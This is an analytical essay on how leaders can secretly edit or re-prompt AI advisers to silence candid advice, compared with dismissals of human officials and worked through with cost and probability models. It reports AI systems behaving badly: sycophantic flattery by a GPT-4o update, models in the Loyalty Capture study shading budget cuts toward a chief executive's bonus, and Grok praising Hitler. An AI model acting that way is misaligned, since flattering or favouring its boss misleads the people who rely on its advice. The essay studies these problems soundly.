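National security is a good argument against a public notice, but a weaker one against a confidential notice. A hostile government might learn from an intelligence adviser's instructions which sources the adviser relies on, and a change in the adviser's answers could reveal doubts about a military plan. A confidential notice could instead go to a legislative intelligence committee with the right clearances, and include the date, the reason and the two sets of answers. But far fewer people would see it, and a governing party that controls the committee may not want to pursue it.

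Notices of harmless updates could also make the important ones easy to miss if an office edits its adviser as often as xAI edited Grok in 2025. An old copy of the SEC's *Form 8-K* estimates an average of 28 hours of work per report. At that rate, an office that edited its adviser 100 times a year would spend 2,800 hours on notices, more than a full-time job, and the reader would soon stop reading them.

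Software could log every edit automatically, and the office could send a notice only when the answers to the secret questions shifted by more than a set amount. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless edits, 100 such edits a year would produce only about one unnecessary notice. The office would have to compare each new version with the one in the last notice. Suppose the threshold is a five-point fall in the share of answers that warn about the deficit. If the office compared each version only with the one before, ten edits that each cut the share by two points would all pass, though together they would cut it by 20 points.

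A principal must also be able to repair a faulty adviser at once. When Grok was praising Hitler in July 2025, a rule requiring 30 days' notice, like the one for inspectors general, would have been absurd. The auditor rule avoids this problem because a company can dismiss its auditor on Monday and file its explanation by Friday.

Notice given after a change comes too late to prevent a bad one. This matters less for an AI adviser than for a person, provided the office has kept the old version. Collins's post may be filled by the time anyone objects, but an office can restore a saved prompt the same day. Comparing the old and new versions can also help an honest principal. If the old version kept forecasting a shortfall that the published accounts ruled out, and the new version doesn't, the two sets of answers are his best evidence that he was correcting a mistake.

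## What the cases share and where they differ

A notice about a changed adviser restrains a leader only if he loses something when people read it. In many of the cases so far, the public knew about a removal within a day and the leader lost very little. The table compares the cases on the same five questions.

| Removal or change | Who learned of it | How soon | Reason required | Cost to the principal | Reversed? |
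|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, 1973 | The country | Same evening | "Extraordinary improprieties" | Impeachment process within ten days | No, but Jaworski continued his work |
| Comey, 2017 | The country | Same day | None | Special counsel inquiry of nearly two years | No, but Mueller continued his work |
| Gallant, March 2023 | The country | Same evening | None | General strike, judges bill paused | Yes, after 15 days |
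| Gallant, November 2024 | The country | Same evening | None | Protests | No |
| Inspectors general, 2025 | The country | Within days | Detailed reasons 30 days ahead, which Trump ignored | A ruling that he broke the law | No |
| Collins and Langan-Riekhof, 2025 | The country | About a day | None | Criticism from Democrats | No |
| McEntarfer, 2025 | The country | Hours | None | Criticism from both parties, a failed nomination | No |
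| Kruse, 2025 | The country | About a day | None | Criticism from Democrats | No |
| Slaughter, 2025 | The country | Same day | Neglect or misconduct, until the Supreme Court struck the rule down | A lawsuit, which Trump won | No |
| Cook, 2025 | The country | Same day | Cause, with notice | A lawsuit, with the Supreme Court against him in 2026 | She never left |
| Krafton's studio leaders, 2025 | The studio, then a court | Days | Serious misconduct | A lawsuit, a longer earnout period, a settlement | Yes for Gill, after 258 days |
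| Grant Thornton, 2009 | Investors | Days | None, but Overstock had to report disagreements | A public rebuttal | No |
| Grok's instructions, February 2025 | Users, then the press | Days | None | Embarrassment | Yes, at once |
| Grok's political edits, July 2025 | Users, then the press | Days | None | Criticism | For about a week |
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | Users | Days | None | Embarrassment | Yes, within a week |
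| GPT-4o's withdrawal, August 2025 | Users | At once | None | Cancelled subscriptions | Yes, for paying users |
| GPT-4o's retirement, 2026 | Users | 15 days ahead | None | Little | No |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The country | Same day | A finding of supply chain risk | Two lawsuits, seven months of replacement work | Only outside the Pentagon |
| Krafton's chief asking ChatGPT a new question, 2025 | A few colleagues, later a court | Five months | None | Nothing in itself | Not applicable |
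| GenAI.mil and the UAE's advisers | Nobody outside knows of any change | – | None known | – | – |

The table includes only changes that somebody found out about, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often offices make secret edits.

### How outsiders found out

When a leader removes a person, someone else has to take over the post, and the person removed can speak publicly. Cox's staff read out his statement within hours, and Gallant held a news conference the same night. Most of the leaders also announced the removals themselves.

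An AI adviser keeps its name and its place on the screen after a change, but outsiders noticed the changes to Grok and GPT-4o because millions of people could compare answers.

Most of the other information came out through lawsuits over the Pentagon's ban and the firings at Krafton. The plaintiffs had lost something a court would recognise, so they could demand documents. A ministry's private chatbot doesn't have millions of users who might notice a change, or anyone who could sue to enforce a contract.

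### When publicity did damage

Leaders suffered when the news reached people who could block something they needed to do. The Histadrut could close Israel's main airport. The House of Representatives could impeach Nixon, and a Delaware judge could give Gill back control of his game. The Democrats who protested when Gabbard fired Collins could not call a hearing. Opinion polls did much less damage, even to Nixon.

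Leaders also depended on the people they asked to do the dismissing. Richardson's refusal turned Cox's removal into a crisis, and McGahn's kept Mueller in his post. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about whole societies, though it offers no evidence on advisers. It argues that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they can't run without people's work and cooperation, and that AI able to replace those people would weaken that dependence. Changing an AI adviser's prompt takes only one person, and the leader could be that person, leaving nobody to refuse as Richardson did.

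Most reversals came within days or weeks. Netanyahu had never formally confirmed Gallant's first dismissal, and OpenAI still had GPT-4o to restore. Gill got his job back after more than eight months, but only because Krafton's contract let a court order his reinstatement.

### The leader's calculation

Let G be what the leader gains by silencing an adviser. He goes ahead if

G > qL + R

where q is the chance that outsiders find out, L is what he loses if they do, and R is what it costs him to replace or change the adviser even if nobody finds out. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

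| | q | L | R | Expected cost, qL + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a human adviser | 0.95 | 100 | 20 | 115 |
| Editing an AI adviser's prompt | 0.05 | 100 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

A leader who would gain 50 from an adviser's silence keeps the human adviser but edits the AI. The expected loss from dismissing the human is about 110 higher than from editing the AI, with secrecy accounting for 90 of the difference and easier replacement for 20. With these numbers, a rule that made edits public would restore most of the restraint even if edits stayed very easy to make. Raising the chance of exposure to 0.95 would increase the expected loss from an edit from 5.1 to 95.1.

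That result depends on people being as angry about an edited prompt as about a sacked official, and the reaction to Grok suggests they aren't. If L for the edit were 10 instead of 100, the same disclosure rule would raise its expected cost only to 9.6, and the leader who stood to gain 50 would still make the edit.

L can also be negative. Many Republicans came to accept Comey's dismissal after Trump fired him, and removing Gallant in 2024 helped Netanyahu keep his ultra-Orthodox partners. Suppose a leader gains 15 in support when the public hears that he has fired a troublesome official. Publicity then encourages him to punish candour, because it reduces his total loss from the dismissal to 0.95 × (−15) + 20, or about 6, which is close to his loss from a secret edit.

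A leader who keeps editing an AI adviser runs a growing risk of being found out. If each edit has a 5% chance of coming to light, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 14 edits does is slightly better than even. xAI edited Grok several times in some weeks, in front of a large audience, and was caught repeatedly. A single well-chosen sentence in a private system would probably escape notice.

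### What no news tells an outsider

A journalist who hears no news about a leader's human adviser has some reason to believe the adviser hasn't been silenced. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader has silenced his adviser this year. Among 1,000 such leaders, 200 have done it. If the advisers are human, 190 of those cases become public and 10 stay hidden. The other 800 leaders did nothing, so she hears no news about 810 leaders, of whom only 10, or about 1%, have silenced their advisers.

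If the advisers are AI systems, only 10 of the 200 cases come out. She hears nothing about the other 990 leaders, and 190 of them, or 19%, have changed the adviser. The silence has barely altered her estimate. In general, if p is her estimate beforehand, the chance after hearing nothing is

p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + 1 − p]

Using a starting estimate of 20% for both favors the AI case, because easy, secret edits should tempt more leaders. If she started at 50% for the AI, hearing nothing would lower her estimate only to 49%.

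An honest leader also loses out. He may have left his AI adviser alone all year, but he can't show it, and a sceptical voter has no reason to give him credit. If outsiders reliably heard about every change, voters could infer from the lack of news that he had made none.

There is some evidence that governments can have fewer publicly visible failures without performing better. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in those with more capable and more digitised administrations, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu interprets this as a sign that such governments absorb failures internally before the public sees them. They may also simply have fewer failures, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Niu calls the study a plausibility probe, and it covers failures in general, not tampering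 specifically.

### An adviser without fear

Governments protect judges and statisticians partly because frightened people soften what they say. A language model has no mortgage or career, so perhaps it doesn't need the same protection.

This is right about one kind of harm, deterrence, which depends on other people hearing of the punishment. Niu retells a story from the ancient Chinese historian Sima Qian, in which the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted in secret, and from then on all the officials were terrified of him. When Hegseth fired Kruse, analysts in other agencies could infer that they risked the same, but an office that edits its chatbot doesn't change how the same model answers in another office.

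The selection effect doesn't depend on fear, though. Suppose each configuration of an AI adviser (a combination of model and instructions) has a 90% chance of objecting to a bad plan, and the leader tries one after another until one agrees. If the tries are independent, he needs ten on average. He has a 65% chance of finding one that agrees within ten tries and a 90% chance within 22, which he could do in an afternoon. Dismissing nine objecting human advisers would cost him 1,035, at the earlier figure of 115 each. Nine edits to the AI would cost him about 46, and less if he tested them privately and put only the last one into service.

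Real configurations of the same model aren't independent, because they share its training. If a model objects because a plan is plainly illegal, a new tone or persona may change nothing. Grok went on giving left-leaning answers on some social questions after xAI tried to push it right. But the leader can search deliberately rather than at random, by writing an instruction aimed at the exact objection or, as Krafton's chief executive did, asking a different question.

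Searching for an adviser that agrees also makes its agreement useless as evidence. Suppose a plan is as likely to be good as bad, and an adviser agrees with 80% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. If the cabinet hears that an adviser nobody has tampered with agrees, it can put the chance that the plan is good at 89%. If the leader would have kept searching until one agreed, he would have got a yes whether the plan was good or bad, so the chance stays at 50%. The leader knows how many tries he needed, but his colleagues see only one confident memo.

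The AI adviser may not need protection, but the people who rely on its answer need to know about the earlier attempts.

### A model that favours its boss

A leader may not have to search if the model already favours whoever it works for. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested this with eight models and 5,757 trials. Each model advised a fictional company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income, roughly the profit from its ordinary business, reached $9.8 million. The forecast was just above the target in some trials and $30,000 short in others. The model recommended how much to spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. Cutting either would raise this year's income and so could secure the bonus, but it would do the company some harm later.

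The researchers changed two sentences of the system prompt so that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They also matched the request to the recipient. Every version told the model to be objective and to consider long-term value.

When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, about $6,000 of a $75,000 programme. Models reporting to the board cut an extra 3.5%, and those reporting to the auditor an extra 4.3%. In a control task about buying equipment that would not affect operating income, the bonus made no detectable difference to any of the three groups.

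The 3.8-point gap between the chief executive and the auditor is the main evidence of loyalty, but it is weak. Its 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 8.6. The p-value of 0.065 that So and Imas report counts only differences in the direction they expected. Counting both directions gives 0.129, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

A follow-up with four models gives better evidence. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The extra cut was 12.2% when the chief executive stood to gain and 4.2% when the other executive did. A third version replaced the bonus with a company earnings target, and the extra cut was 13.6%. Some of the effect may therefore come from models pursuing whatever target appears in the documents, with loyalty to the chief executive adding to it.

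The models also differed a great deal. Five of the eight responded clearly to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive. OpenAI's o4-mini did not, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted very slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers chose the eight after pilot tests to include models they expected to be more and less responsive, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common the problem is. All eight are also older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Nobody ran the test on people, who might have favoured the boss more than the models did.

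The attempts to fix the bias are useful for anyone who writes instructions for an AI adviser:

- Asking the model to consider all stakeholders, not only its boss, made almost no difference.
- Telling it to identify conflicts of interest before recommending anything reduced the effect by perhaps a quarter, but the estimate is very uncertain.
- Telling it that the $250,000 bonus was a conflict and must not influence the recommendation reduced the extra cut from 9.7% to 1.9%.

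A specific warning worked much better than general appeals to fairness, which did little. But its writer has to know what the boss wants, and the boss's office can delete it. An office could also bias its adviser with a line that looks routine, such as "you report to the minister". If *Loyalty Capture* is right, that line alone could shift the advice on subjects where the minister has a stake.

### When flattering advice still helps

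Biased advice does harm only if it leads people to make worse decisions, and the best evidence on that is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as working out a tax bill, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. For each, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or to talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

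The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12. These improvements are modest, but 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The chatbot probably helped because even its flattering answers contained facts and objections the user had not thought of.

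The more flattering version raised the share of supporting arguments to 77% and left people about as far apart as they would have been without any AI. On this evidence, a leader who makes his adviser moderately more agreeable loses the benefit of having one, but is no worse off than a leader without one.

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the more flattering version reduced errors by less and made people more certain of their answers. If a minister is wrong slightly more often and is much more certain, his human colleagues will presumably find him harder to correct.

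The participants also rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. This counts against the idea that everyone will gradually choose a flatterer, although OpenAI's trial users had liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Perhaps people enjoy agreement only up to a point.

None of the participants could rewrite the chatbot's instructions or keep trying other chatbots until one agreed with them. A minister who has already promised parliament a balanced budget has a much stronger motive than they did to do both. Most users may have little wish to silence an AI adviser, but the restraint matters for the few who do.

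### Why human advisers say yes

Comparing an edited chatbot with an ideally candid human would be unfair, because employees shade their advice even when nobody threatens them. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains this with an economic model. As the blog post *Why Yes Men* summarizes it, a boss wants to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can get a good estimate by working hard, and the boss has a rougher one of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only against his own estimate.

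Under performance pay, an employee who has some idea of what the boss thinks will move her answer towards it. If her research points to 40 and she suspects he expects 60, for example, she might report 50. She does this even though the boss wants honest work and has set up a reasonable way of rewarding it. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up performance pay and accept less effort in exchange for honesty.

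An AI adviser could escape this dilemma because nobody has to pay it to make an effort, so a leader could get both hard work and honesty. In practice the problem can return during training, as it did when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward signals. But a vendor can correct it for every user at once, while a firm has to deal with its yes men one at a time.

### A ruler who pays for bad advice

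The formula G > qL + R leaves out the harm a leader suffers from no longer hearing the truth, even if the edit stays secret. Let V be the harm he expects from the worse decisions that follow. If V is 60, his expected loss from a secret edit rises from 5.1 to 65.1, so a leader who would gain 50 from silence leaves the adviser alone. This is the best reason to think that AI won't remove all restraint on punishing candour.

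Rulers sometimes accept this cost knowingly. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) model a ruler who depends on an adviser to tell him whether he is in danger. If he is, he must take costly precautions. A disloyal adviser who sees the danger can tell him that all is well, let him fall and collect a reward from the opposition.

In an example with invented numbers, the ruler is in danger 30% of the time. An adviser earns 1 for staying loyal and suffers a punishment of 5 for lying if the ruler survives.

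1. An expert adviser always knows whether the danger is real. He lies only when the ruler is certain to fall, so any reward above 1 is enough to buy him.
2. A mediocre adviser always notices real danger but also sees it half the time when there is none. When he thinks the ruler is in danger, he is right only 46% of the time. If he lies, he will more often than not face a surviving ruler and the punishment. The opposition would have to offer him more than 8.

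A frightened ruler prefers a mediocre adviser, who is loyal because he can't be sure which side will win. Rulers who have repressed their opponents have more to fear from losing power, so they choose worse advisers and eventually make disastrous decisions. Egorov and Sonin offer this as an explanation for the invasion of Ukraine, among other cases. It is a theory, but they cite several empirical studies that found autocrats do trade competence for loyalty.

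The opposition can't offer an AI adviser a post in the next government, so a ruler could have an adviser that is both expert and loyal. He would then have one less reason to prefer an ignorant one. Such an adviser might spare his country some catastrophic mistakes, though it might also keep him in power longer. But he would have to trust whoever made and runs the system. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude, and a ruler with the same fear about a foreign vendor might choose a weaker model built at home.

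V also restrains a leader less than it seems, because the harm arrives late and much of it may fall on other people. Krafton's chief executive ended up in the lawsuit Maria Park had warned him about, so he bore at least part of the harm himself. But a minister who stops his adviser from forecasting unemployment may have moved to another job before unemployment rises, and the people who lose their jobs work elsewhere. If his chief of staff made the edit, the minister doesn't know there is anything to weigh.

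### MacArthur and the case for an easy dismissal

Making advisers harder to dismiss protects bad ones as well as candid ones. In 1951 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War, wanted to bomb China. President Harry Truman refused, and MacArthur kept arguing in public. Truman dismissed him on 11 April.

In his statement, reproduced by the Truman Library (1951), Truman called vigorous debate vital to a free democracy but said that military commanders must follow orders. The White House published its evidence the same day, including a December 1950 directive requiring officials to clear public statements on foreign and military policy with Washington, a reminder sent to MacArthur in March, and MacArthur's letter to the Republican leader in the House, who had made it public on 5 April. By then Truman had put up with the general for more than half a year.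 According to the Truman Library Institute, he called the letter "rank insubordination" in his diary on 6 April and recalled a long statement that MacArthur had sent directly to a veterans' organisation the previous summer.

Truman was right to expect trouble. Swift's *Americans Divided on Truman Firing MacArthur* reports that in Gallup's poll of 16–21 April, 66% of Americans disapproved of the dismissal and 25% approved. Among people listed in *Who's Who in America*, a directory of prominent Americans, 51% approved and 46% disapproved. Most of the public took MacArthur's side even though Truman had a specific reason and had published documents to support it. The size of L seems to depend at least as much on the adviser's popularity as on whether the leader has treated him fairly.

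A high cost of dismissal also protects incompetent advisers. If replacing a poor adviser would gain the leader 60 but dismissing her costs 115, he keeps her and goes on receiving bad advice. With an AI adviser, he can simply fix the problem, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o was praising delusions.

Anyone trying to restore some restraint on changing AI advisers should therefore choose carefully which part of the cost to raise. A higher R, for example through a compulsory six-month approval process, would burden an office repairing a fault as much as one hiding a deficit. Raising q through prompt disclosure would burden the first office much less, since its reason will usually survive inspection. Truman disclosed nearly everything and still lost the argument with the public in the short run. But he could publish the directive because somebody had put it in writing four months before he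 needed it, and an office that edits its AI adviser will need the same kind of record.
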